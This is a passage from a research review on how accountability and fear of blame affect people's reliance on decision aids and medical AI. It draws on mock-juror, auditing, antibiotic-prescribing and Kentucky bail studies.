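Having to justify every decision improved performance when there was no aid. With an aid, it did not improve performance or increase agreement with the aid's advice. Having to justify only disagreements with the aid increased agreement in all conditions. Jones and colleagues found partial support for the idea that this also led to better performance than having to justify everything, and they recommended it as an inexpensive policy for organisations that want an aid to have more influence. With a poor aid, however, the policy will lead to more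 commission errors among people who would otherwise have caught the aid's mistakes.

It is unclear whether the rule worked through fear of blame. Writing a justification takes effort, even if nobody will ever read it. If k is the cost of that effort and a person pays it only when overriding, she will follow the aid when

p > (F − k) ÷ (F + V).

With F and V both equal to 10 and k equal to 2, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.40. She now follows some advice she thinks is probably wrong, to avoid the paperwork. When she must justify every decision, k applies whether she follows the advice or overrides it, so it cancels out and the threshold returns to 0.50. Both this explanation and the one based on blame fit what Jones and colleagues found. A fourth group that had to write down its reasons for overriding and then destroy them would show how much of the effect was due to effort alone.

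The threat of a lawsuit seems to make auditors rely more on an aid. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) ran an experiment with 118 audit practitioners, reported in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*. The practitioners relied more on the aid's recommendations when the risk of litigation was high, and also when internal control risk was high, meaning that the client's own safeguards were less likely to catch errors. Gomaa and colleagues worried that legal and regulatory pressure could create a "check list" mentality, in which auditors gave up their own judgment to comply.

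The litigation result is the better evidence of defensive deference, because a greater chance of being sued doesn't in itself make the aid more accurate, whereas an auditor may sensibly want more help with a client whose safeguards are weak. But auditors might also see litigation risk as a sign that the client is difficult to audit. And if the aid tended to recommend extra work, auditors who feared a lawsuit could have agreed with it out of caution.

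Gomaa and colleagues found that legal risk increased reliance, while Boatsman and colleagues found that penalties reduced it. One possible reason is that a penalty for errors applies however the auditor made them, while a lawyer can ask why she ignored a warning from her own firm's system. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess. When an employer or a court raises the stakes, the effect may also depend on whether people expect following the aid to count in their favour.

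### Advertising staff with different superiors

*Do the Right Thing*, Brown's study of a simulated meeting at advertising agencies, shows that the same demand for justification can push people in opposite directions. Account, research and creative staff first privately judged 12 advertisements. They then received market research and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Brown varied how accountable the staff expected to be and how informative the research was, and estimated how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own earlier judgment.

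Among account and research staff, those held accountable gave the research more weight than those who were not, while among creative staff they gave it less. Brown attributes this to the supervisors they usually answered to, who tend to favour numbers and analysis in account and research departments, and empathy and personal judgment in creative ones.

An average across the whole agency could have hidden both effects. For example, if accountability raised the weight on research from 0.5 to 0.7 in one department and lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3 in another of the same size, the average would stay at 0.5. A researcher who ignored departments would then report that accountability had no effect. The same may have happened with the airline pilots, if they had different ideas of what their interviewer wanted.

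Accountability also made people pay closer attention to the quality of the research. When the research was uninformative, accountable staff put more weight on their private judgments. We would want the same from someone using an aid, so accountability did more than make people conform. But it also made them more confident in their predictions, regardless of how accurate those predictions were.

Unlike an aid's recommendation, the market research didn't tell anyone what to predict. Brown also didn't assign people to departments at random, so creative staff may have distrusted research long before they worked for a creative director, and having to justify themselves may have made them defend that belief. To isolate the effect of the audience, an experimenter would have to tell people from the same department that they would answer to different superiors.

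In a 2002 study by Wilks, described by Aghazadeh and colleagues, auditors assessed whether a company could stay in business. Subordinates who knew their supervisor's preferences were more likely to provide evidence that agreed with the supervisor's views. Those views were about the company, though, not a decision aid. Experiments in which a superior openly favours or distrusts an algorithm are hard to find. This is a serious gap, because most employees have some idea of what their manager thinks of the software.

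### Valuing a house for oneself or for a lender

Aghazadeh and colleagues varied the audience indirectly. They asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others would report it on a small business loan application that a lender would review.

Each participant gave an estimate, then received a second one from either an algorithm called eValEstate or a human estate agent called Val Jones. The second estimate was always 6% below the participant's own. Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were within $5,000 of the eventual sale price. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The two figures marked "about" follow from the averages they report for both advisers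 together.

| Adviser | Accuracy rate | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Not given | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm | 90% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Human | Not given | about 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Human | 90% | about 0.67 | 0.79 |

Participants who knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy gave its estimate significantly more weight if they were reporting to a lender. If someone first valued the house at $300,000, the algorithm's estimate would be $282,000. A weight of 0.53 would reduce the person's valuation by about $9,500, and a weight of 0.72 would reduce it by about $13,000.

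Something about the algorithm made it more attractive when someone else would read the figure. A wish to seem modest doesn't explain this. Moving towards the advice always meant giving a lower value, so people who wanted to seem modest to a lender would have moved further towards the human agent as well, but they hardly did when no accuracy rate was given.

Aghazadeh and colleagues think the algorithm's apparent objectivity drew people to it. In a second experiment, 101 people had to report a value to a lender and chose either a human or an algorithm as their adviser. Of those told to be accurate, 37% chose the algorithm, compared with 54% of those told to be objective. Participants thought humans were more prone to bias and algorithms slightly more prone to error. So some people may choose an algorithm because its advice looks impartial, even though they suspect it makes more mistakes. That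 would come close to defensive deference, but the difference between the groups was only suggestive, and the instructions asked people to be objective rather than to appear objective.

The main experiment has weaknesses too. It gives only weak evidence that accountability makes people more critical of an algorithm with a known error rate, as the researchers had expected. In the table, the 90% figure increased the weight on the algorithm only among people deciding whether to sell. But the p-value for the difference between the two groups was 0.06 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.12 on an ordinary two-tailed test. The loan application also produced only a little more accountability. Participants rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82 out of 7 when reporting to a lender and 3.44 when deciding whether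 to sell.

Professional auditors may expect their audience to be less accepting of algorithms. According to Aghazadeh and colleagues, studies of algorithms in financial reporting and auditing have generally found that people give an algorithm's advice less weight than a human's, especially when the risk of inspection is high. An inspector may want to know how the auditor arrived at a figure, and it is easier to get that explanation from a human specialist than from an algorithm. A homeowner filling in a loan form, by contrast, may expect to be asked only where the figure came from.

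### Is it deference or trust?

Someone who follows an aid more when she is accountable may have good reason to trust it. Having to justify her decision could have made her think about the aid's record and realise that it is better than her own. People who reported a house value to a lender may have thought hard about whether they or the algorithm were more likely to be right, and concluded that it was the algorithm. The weight they gave to the advice doesn't rule this out, because the house had no correct value to compare with their estimates.

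Aghazadeh and colleagues asked participants how credible they found the advice and how credible they thought others would find it. If accountable people had rated the algorithm no higher themselves but had expected others to rate it higher, that would have pointed to deference. But the researchers averaged the two answers into a single measure of credibility, which can't distinguish trust from the wish to satisfy someone else.

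The best evidence of defensive deference would be people following advice that they privately think is probably wrong. An experimenter could show participants a recommendation and pay them for an accurate, anonymous estimate of the chance that it is right. The experimenter would then tell some of them that they must justify their decision to a superior who favours the aid. Suppose that, among people who put the chance at 30%, one in ten followed the recommendation without an audience and six in ten followed it with one. Trust could not easily explain the difference, because both groups had the same low opinion of the advice.

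The timing of the estimate matters because an accountable doctor who knows that her consultant likes the software may come to believe in it too, just as people in the experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger seem to have come to share their audience's political views. If the experimenter asked for her estimate only after that, she would honestly report that the advice was probably right, which would make her conformity look like trust in the software.

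The superior's opinion is also evidence of the aid's quality. A consultant who has used the software for years may favour it because it works, so a junior doctor who learns of his opinion has good reason to rate the software more highly. An experimenter could avoid this by tossing a coin in front of the participants to decide whether the superior will argue for or against the aid. His position would then be no evidence of the aid's quality, and any effect on the participants' decisions would have to come from wanting to please him or avoid his criticism.

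None of the experiments described here meets this standard. That includes the one in which pilots broke their own rule by shutting down a healthy engine, because any who already believed in signs of fire that didn't exist when they acted would have thought the warning was right.

Even clear proof of defensive deference would not show that deferring made decisions worse. The students in the 1986 experiment who were paid for correct answers got 63% right, but would have got 70% right if they had always followed the rule. A supervisor who insisted on the rule would have improved their results, even if they had obeyed only to avoid an argument. The same insistence would make results worse in a task where people can spot an aid's mistakes by looking at a gauge.

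## How observers and mock jurors blame people who follow or override advice

A doctor who follows a decision aid to protect herself expects people to blame her less for following bad advice than for ignoring good advice. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether this is true by giving judges, students, doctors or members of the public a vignette, which is a description of a case that went wrong, and asking what they think of the person who made the decision. In a mock-juror study, lay people read or watch the case as if they were on a jury and judge whether someone is liable.

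In most of these experiments, people judged someone who overrode an aid more harshly than someone who followed one. The results are less consistent on whether people judge someone who had an aid more or less harshly than someone who had none, and few researchers have studied whether it matters if the person checked the aid.

### Auditors and doctors before modern AI

Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, asked American judges to assess an auditor after an alleged audit failure. They expected judges to treat an aid developed by auditors as a sign of how auditors should work, so that using it fully would protect an auditor and using it partly would count against him. Judges did see an auditor who partly used the aid as more liable than one who had no aid, but full use did not reduce liability when the aid failed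 to find the error.

In an experiment by Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002), jurors held an auditor who overrode a highly reliable decision aid more responsible than one who hadn't used it. They held an auditor who followed the aid less responsible than the one who hadn't used it, even though its recommendation turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made virtually no difference to their judgments.

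Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates cases with bad outcomes. The doctor had agreed with a computerised aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it, or not used one. Participants found less fault with a doctor who agreed with the aid, or followed it against his own opinion, than with one who had no aid. They found a doctor who defied the aid about as much at fault as one without it, whereas auditors faced extra blame for overriding a reliable aid.

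The medical students judged the cases less harshly than the undergraduates did, but when asked how a layperson would judge each case, they accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers. They seem to have known which mistakes their audience would forgive, as defensive deference requires.

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow used a much more realistic case, reported in a conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006). They sent a DVD of a malpractice trial to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service and got usable answers from 655. The doctor on trial had to decide whether a patient had appendicitis. In half of the eight versions, he used a scoring system based on the patient's symptoms. In every version, he either did what the score implied or did the opposite, and the patient came to the same harm. The 249 jurors who thought the doctor had failed to meet the standard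 of care, meaning the care the law expects of a competent doctor, also chose a punishment on a 10-point scale. They were harshest towards a doctor who had used the scoring system and gone against it.

The conference abstract also reports that jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who ignored a high score. But the published article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that using the aid had no influence on whether jurors thought the doctor had met the standard of care. The article is later and fuller, so it is safer to conclude that ignoring the aid increased the punishment of doctors whom jurors already considered liable.

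Comparing people who follow an aid with people who defy it can mislead, because a doctor who defies a score based on symptoms is also going against the symptoms. Jurors sided more often with a doctor who operated when there were many symptoms and held back when there were few than with one who did the reverse. Without the versions in which the doctor had no aid, the researchers might have mistaken disapproval of a poor reading of the symptoms for disapproval of ignoring a computer.

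People can think less of doctors who use a diagnostic aid. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports this result from two experiments in which students imagined being patients with a possible broken ankle or a possible blood clot. A later study, summarised in ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), found that patients had less confidence in the ability of doctors who used an electronic aid but were less likely to blame them for bad outcomes. Similarly, in Pezzo and Pezzo's experiment with 59 undergraduates, using an aid made a correct diagnosis look less impressive and an incorrect one less bad.

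### When an AI recommends the usual treatment, or an unusual one

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law might discourage doctors from following AI systems that recommend unusual treatments, because courts tend to favour standard care. To test whether potential jurors also favour it, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an approved AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how far a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

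Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German members of the public and with German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and have no lay jury to decide between rival experts. The table groups the average ratings by what the doctor gave the patient. Higher numbers mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

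| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, but its confidence intervals fit 6.07.)

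In the first American sample, a doctor who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose against it, and this advantage was the same for either dose. Giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. People seem to have treated the AI's support and the standard dose as separate reasons to favour the doctor, and added their effects together.

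When the AI recommends standard care, both considerations favour accepting its advice, and a doctor who rejected it lost 1.90 points. When it recommends something unusual, the two considerations conflict. In 2020, accepting the unusual advice still scored 0.54 points higher than rejecting it, so choosing the standard dose did not protect the doctor.

The AI's support had a much smaller effect in the second American sample, at 0.42 points for either dose. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI between 2020 and 2023, but the question's wording also changed, and the later participants explicitly imagined being jurors in a lawsuit. Among the German public, the effect was 0.30 points for a doctor who gave the standard dose and almost nothing for one who gave the non-standard dose.

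German doctors were lenient towards everyone, which matters if a court may ask one of them for an opinion. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the doctors' judgements of accepting and rejecting unusual advice as statistically equivalent, but with only 248 doctors, this claim is weaker than it sounds. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference of less than half a standard deviation, here about 0.7 points, as equivalent. Their interval for the advantage of accepting the advice runs from −0.12 to 0.67, so the doctors could have favoured acceptance by more than the American public did.

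Neither experiment included a doctor without an AI system. The results can show which choice looks better for a doctor who already has the system's advice, but they can't show whether the hospital increased her risk by buying the system, as Tobia and colleagues point out. The vignettes also leave out whether she checked the dose in any other way.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which participants judged a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality and been sued by the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports more than 1,300 participants. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if it had missed it too. Bernstein warned that missing something the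 AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that people judged a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI less harshly when they were told how often it makes mistakes. To see why this information should matter, suppose that 20 of 1,000 brain scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those along with 10% of the healthy scans. It then flags 116 scans, 98 of which are healthy. The radiologist knows that about 84% of flags are false alarms, so dismissing one after looking at the scan is routine for her. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged this scan and that the patient had a bleed will imagine someone ignoring a clear warning.

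The same group then varied how the radiologist worked, in a study in *Nature Health* described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In the study, 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered brain damage after a radiologist dismissed a correct AI flag. In one version she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33).

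This is the most useful result for anyone who wants people to check a machine, because the radiologist made the same mistake and did the same harm in both versions. But the second radiologist both read the scan twice and formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. A third version, with both readings after the flag, would show which of these jurors valued. Jurors may also have reasoned that a bleed a specialist missed twice must have been hard to see, in which case they forgave her because the scan was difficult rather than because she was diligent.

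### Who gets blamed in each case

These studies compared the person being judged with someone who had the same aid and made the opposite choice, or with someone who had no aid. Many of the apparent disagreements between the studies come from mixing up these two comparisons.

| Advice | User's choice | Outcome | Blame compared with the opposite choice | Blame compared with having no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
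| Wrong | Followed | Harm | Less, in the studies by Pezzo and Pezzo, Lowe and colleagues (reliable aid) and Tobia and colleagues | Less for Pezzo and Pezzo and Lowe and colleagues (reliable aid); no less for Anderson and colleagues |
| Right | Overridden | Harm | More, in the same studies | More for Lowe and colleagues (reliable aid); about the same for Pezzo and Pezzo |
| Right | Followed | No harm | No result | No blame, but less credit for Pezzo and Pezzo |
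| Wrong | Overridden | No harm | No result | No result |

Studies that compare blame for following advice with blame for overriding it have fairly consistent results, at least for aids that people have reason to trust. This is the comparison that matters to a doctor looking at a recommendation. A hospital deciding whether to buy the aid needs to compare blame with and without it, and the evidence on that comparison conflicts.

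The empty last row also matters because it covers people who correctly reject wrong advice. A pilot who reads her gauges and rejects a false fire warning has done what an airline should want, but there is no accident and nobody sues. Experiments that begin with an injured patient can't measure whether anyone would give her credit for a decision like that.

### Why do people forgive following?

One possible reason is that people use the aid to work out what a competent professional would have done, as Anderson and colleagues suspected of judges. Tobia and colleagues found some evidence for this when they also asked whether most doctors in similar circumstances would have made the same decision. Accepting or rejecting the AI's advice affected those answers and the ratings of reasonableness in the same way. Tobia and colleagues expect the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as these systems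 become more common, because ignoring their advice will look more unusual.

People can also give an aid's advice less weight when it conflicts with an existing standard. They rated a doctor lower for giving the fivefold dose of chemotherapy, even with the AI's approval, because they already knew the usual treatment. In the radiology cases, the AI's flag did not conflict with any accepted practice, so nothing weakened it as evidence against the radiologist.

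Knowledge of the outcome adds to the effect. The thesis *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* distinguishes a hindsight effect, in which people who know what happened think it was more predictable than it was, from an outcome effect, in which they think less of the person because things turned out badly. It proposes that the hindsight effect helps cause the outcome effect, and that a bad outcome can also raise the standard jurors expect, because professional standards are open to interpretation. *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors’ evaluations* (Lowe and Reckers, 2006) describes outcome effects as robust in research on auditors' liability.

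Hindsight probably explains why overriding attracts more blame, because it changes how the advice looks. If someone overrode good advice, the file contains the right answer, timestamped, and a note that she rejected it, but there may be nothing in the file to show that someone who followed bad advice could have known better. An outcome effect alone can't explain the difference, since the patient was harmed in both cases.

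If so, people might be much less forgiving of a commission error in the strict sense, where better information was available. When airline pilots faced a false fire warning, five other indicators could have shown them that the engine was fine. A juror who saw a photograph of those indicators might blame a pilot for obeying the warning as readily as other jurors blamed the radiologist for dismissing the flag. The cancer vignette comes closest to this case. The doctor who accepted the fivefold dose knew the standard one, and the American participants still thought her more reasonable than a doctor who kept to the standard dose against the AI's advice. But a personalised dose might be better for a particular patient, whereas a normal gauge directly contradicts a fire warning.

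What people know about the aid's accuracy explains some of the remaining differences. Jurors' views of auditors hardly changed when the aid was unreliable, but jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they were given an error rate. Most of the other vignettes give no error rate, so participants have to assume one. Someone who assumes that a hospital would buy only excellent software will think that a doctor needs a very good reason to ignore it.

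### How users and observers see the same decision

The people who judge a decision usually weren't there when someone made it. In *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) studied what difference this makes by pairing participants. One, the actor, made decisions with the help of an automated system while the other watched. The study used two systems with different capabilities.

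The actors and observers agreed on much, including how capable the person and the system were and, broadly, how much the person contributed. But actors tended to blame the system, not their own limitations, for bad outcomes, while observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when judging the actor's responsibility. Douer and Meyer conclude that managers may blame people for bad outcomes when those people were right to trust the system.

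Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, its user would be right in 70 working alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she always follows the system, she will make five errors, and her own first opinion will have been right in three or four of them. A manager who reviews only the errors will conclude that she keeps giving up good judgments because a computer disagrees. But if she had always acted on her own opinion, she would have corrected those three or four errors and made 28 or 29 new ones. To judge her fairly, the manager would also need to see the cases in which she followed the system and it was right.

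She would deserve some blame if she could have discovered the five errors by reading a gauge, even though the system's record was excellent. But the example is about people who have only their own opinion to weigh against the machine's advice. Douer and Meyer warn that such people may interfere more than they should, and blame from a manager who ignores the system's record would give them another reason to do so. In most of the mock-juror studies, the pressure was instead to follow the aid, because its advice counted against anyone who rejected it.

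Observers' views about who is responsible don't always affect how much they punish the decision maker. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision makers who had received selfish or generous advice from a human or an AI. When someone followed selfish advice, participants assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (37.79 versus 35.74, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation). They did not punish the person any less when the adviser was human. The experiment tested selfishness rather than error, but it suggests caution in using responsibility ratings alone to infer how observers would punish someone.

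Managers evaluating an employee showed a similar gap between explanation and consequence. Hudspeth (2025), in *AI in the Workplace*, recruited 121 people with management experience to assess a product developer who had started using AI. The developer had scored 53 out of 100 the year before. Participants read articles presenting AI as either reliable or unreliable, predicted this year's score, and then learned whether the developer's plan for a client had succeeded or failed.

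| | AI presented as reliable | AI presented as unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Score managers expected | 65.4 | 56.5 |
| Score after success | 75.9 | 73.9 |
| Score after failure | 41.1 | 32.1 |
| Credit for success (0 = all to the AI, 100 = all to the employee) | 52.5 | 64.8 |
| Blame for failure (same scale) | 55.4 | 48.7 |

After a success, managers who thought AI was reliable tended to give it more of the credit than those who thought it was unreliable, but both groups gave the employee about the same score. After a failure, managers who thought AI was unreliable scored the employee nine points lower than the others did, although they did not put significantly more of the blame on her. Hudspeth suggests that they may have questioned her decision to rely on a poor tool, or that the managers who had expected more started from a higher score and didn't lower it enough.

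If the first explanation is right, an employee can be blamed because the tool she uses has a bad reputation, even when nobody knows whether the tool caused the failure. For auditors, by contrast, using an aid made almost no difference to jurors' judgments when the aid had low reliability. But those jurors were judging how an auditor had responded to a recommendation. The managers knew only that the developer had used AI, not whether she had followed its suggestions, changed them or checked them.

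### What a written case leaves out

Vignettes isolate causes very well, but they are a much poorer guide to how often doctors will lose in court.

Real jurors hear a case over days and watch lawyers challenge the witnesses. A handbook chapter, *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, notes that leaving out cross-examination or using college students can make mock-jury results less applicable to real trials. Tobia and colleagues add that each side would normally call an expert, one to defend the AI's advice and the other to criticise it. A good expert for the radiologist would explain how many flags are false alarms. Since learning the error rate alone softened people's judgments, the penalty for overriding an AI may well be smaller in a trial with competent lawyers than in a vignette that doesn't mention the error rate.

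Jurors also have to agree. In the *Nature Health* experiment, individual support for the patient fell from 75% to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan twice. If we drew 12 jurors at random from each group, the chance that at least seven would initially side with the patient would fall from about 94% to 47%. If juries usually ended up where their first majority stood, a 22-point difference in individual support would become a 47-point difference in verdicts. But discussion might change minds, for instance if one juror asked how often the AI was wrong. Experiments in which people answer alone can't show which would happen.

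Tobia and colleagues also excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished their study, nearly all for failing comprehension questions, though including them did not change the conclusions. The repetition kept 1,202 of its 2,291 American participants. Courts don't give jurors a comprehension test, so a real jury would have included some of the people who failed.

Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a verdict, but expectations about juries still influence the settlements, so the experiments have some bearing on those cases. Direct evidence is only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the first claims to name AI as a possible factor have reached NHS Resolution, which handles negligence cases against England's health service.

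Mock jurors judge cases in which the patient has already been harmed, but a doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit also depends on how likely harm is. Suppose a jury would find against her 60% of the time if she overrode the AI and harm followed, but only 30% of the time if she followed the AI and harm followed. If she has good reason to think that following it would harm the patient in 10% of cases and overriding it in 2%, her risk of losing a lawsuit is 3% if she follows and 1.2% if she overrides. With these numbers, overriding carries the lower legal risk whenever it reduces the chance of harm by more than half. If a doctor can tell which choice is more dangerous, deferring to the AI because jurors dislike overrides may therefore increase her own legal risk as well as the patient's risk of harm.

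### Which kind of blame would make people check?

People who expect more blame for overriding a recommendation than for following it will accept it with less confidence that it is right. If they would be blamed just as much whether or not they checked, checking can leave them worse off. A radiologist who looks closely at a flagged scan and sees no bleed has to choose between her own judgment and her legal safety, a choice she could have avoided by ordering more tests straight away. Baird told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to do it, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up as a result.

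If blame depended on whether people checked the advice, checking would protect them whether they followed it or overrode it. The lower blame for the radiologist who read the scan twice is the best sign that observers can judge this way, but both radiologists in that experiment had overridden the AI. For someone who cares only about avoiding blame to have a reason to check, observers would also have to blame people more for following bad advice unchecked than for following it after a check. If observers forgive everyone who follows the AI, the easiest way to avoid blame is still to follow it without checking.

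None of these experiments varies both whether people follow the advice and whether they check it. One that did could describe a harmful decision in four versions, in which a doctor follows or overrides an AI, either after checking other evidence or without looking at it. It should state the AI's error rate, and the evidence should be good enough that a careful check would usually have found the mistake. If mock jurors most harshly blamed the doctor who followed the AI without checking, fear of blame would push people to check. If they most harshly blamed both doctors who overrode it, an employer who wanted staff to check would have to counteract their expectations of how a jury would judge them.

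Written reasons could give observers something to judge besides a clinician's disagreement with the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that the reason be something other than that the system produced it. This is stricter than the common rule that only overrides need an explanation, which made people agree with an aid more often when researchers tested it. A doctor who had to write down what she saw on the scan before accepting a flag could no longer use the AI's recommendation as her whole defence, and a colleague who rejected a flag would have her own evidence to show a court.

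## Accountability and reliance in systems already in use

Doctors and judges answer to colleagues, courts and the public for years, while students in an experiment answer to a researcher they may never see again. Researchers can seldom choose who has to answer for what, so they have difficulty testing how this longer accountability affects the use of decision aids. The best evidence comes from a trial in which doctors had to justify prescribing antibiotics against an alert, and from a change in Kentucky's bail law. In both cases, people had to give reasons only when they went against the software.

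### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

Antibiotics don't cure influenza or most cases of acute bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested three ways to discourage this. The researchers randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three for 18 months. All the clinicians also received education about the prescribing guidelines.

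Two of the measures were built into the software that holds patients' records. "Suggested alternatives" offered other treatments when a clinician tried to prescribe an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. "Accountable justification" prompted the clinician to type a reason for the prescription, which became part of the patient's record. The third measure, peer comparison, was an email that compared each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers.

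*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a systematic review, describes how the justification alert worked in a smaller pilot trial. The alert summarised the guidelines and warned clinicians that others would be able to read their reason for prescribing antibiotics. If they typed nothing, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order didn't have to give a reason.

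In the main trial, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% in practices with the justification alert, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices that received only the education. The alert therefore reduced inappropriate prescribing by about seven percentage points more than education alone (95% confidence interval about 3 to 9). A practice that compared its own rates before and after would have credited the alert with an 18-point reduction, more than twice its actual effect.

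The pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows that such a comparison can mislead. Prescribing for these infections fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but none of the three measures had a significant effect. All the clinicians had completed a lesson on the guidelines and presumably knew that researchers were following their prescribing, so even those without an alert may have felt accountable.

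Because Meeker and colleagues assigned the alert at random, we can be fairly confident that it caused the extra reduction in the main trial. It is less clear that accountability was the reason, because the alert also reminded clinicians of the guidelines at the right moment and made prescribing an antibiotic slightly more work. The other alert, which suggested alternatives without asking for a reason, was followed by a reduction about five points larger than in the education-only practices, though the difference could have been due to chance. Having to justify a prescription may therefore have added only a couple of points to what a well-timed reminder would have achieved.

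The trial also doesn't show whether clinicians checked the software's advice more carefully. The researchers counted a prescription as inappropriate if it went against the guidelines, which the alert was built to enforce. Cancelling an order would count as an improvement whether the doctor had examined the patient again or just wanted to avoid typing. If a patient diagnosed with bronchitis actually had pneumonia, cancelling the antibiotic would be a commission error, but it would improve the doctor's score. Measuring reliance properly would require independent doctors to review a sample of patients and decide who needed an antibiotic.

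Doctors could also avoid the alert by recording a different diagnosis. To account for this, the pilot trial measured the antibiotic prescribing rate for all respiratory infections together, which also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%. Relabelling therefore can't explain the whole decline in the pilot, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the justification alert.

Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) reports what happened in the year after the main trial ended:

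| Group | Inappropriate prescribing at the end of the trial | 12 months later | Change relative to education only (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | +6.5 points (4.2 to 8.8) |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | +3.9 points (1.1 to 6.7) |

The justification group's advantage over the education-only group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, while the peer comparison group kept more than half of its advantage. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, the researchers thought peer comparison might have lasted better because it didn't depend on prompts, and because careful prescribing may have become part of how clinicians saw themselves. This resembles the idea that accountability works on pilots only when they have internalised it. Having to type reasons for 18 months doesn't seem to have made clinicians internalise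 it much, so an organisation that relies on such an alert will probably need to keep it switched on.

### What a recommendation did to Kentucky's judges

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. In a 2018 case described in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a judge set bail at $7,500 for a man who could not pay it, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

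Judges make these decisions in a few minutes, over the phone, after a court employee has described the case. From March 2011, the employee used a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for things such as previous convictions and missed court dates. The employee could tell the judge whether the total meant a low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24) risk that the defendant would fail to appear or be arrested again, but not the exact score.

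In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk, but the state calculated risk scores as before. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. She reasons that if a recommendation matters only for the information it carries, the law should have had no effect, because judges already had the risk levels. But if a recommendation also protects judges from blame when a released defendant commits a crime, they should have become more lenient.

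Judges became more lenient after the law. Before it, they set no money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, this share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation.

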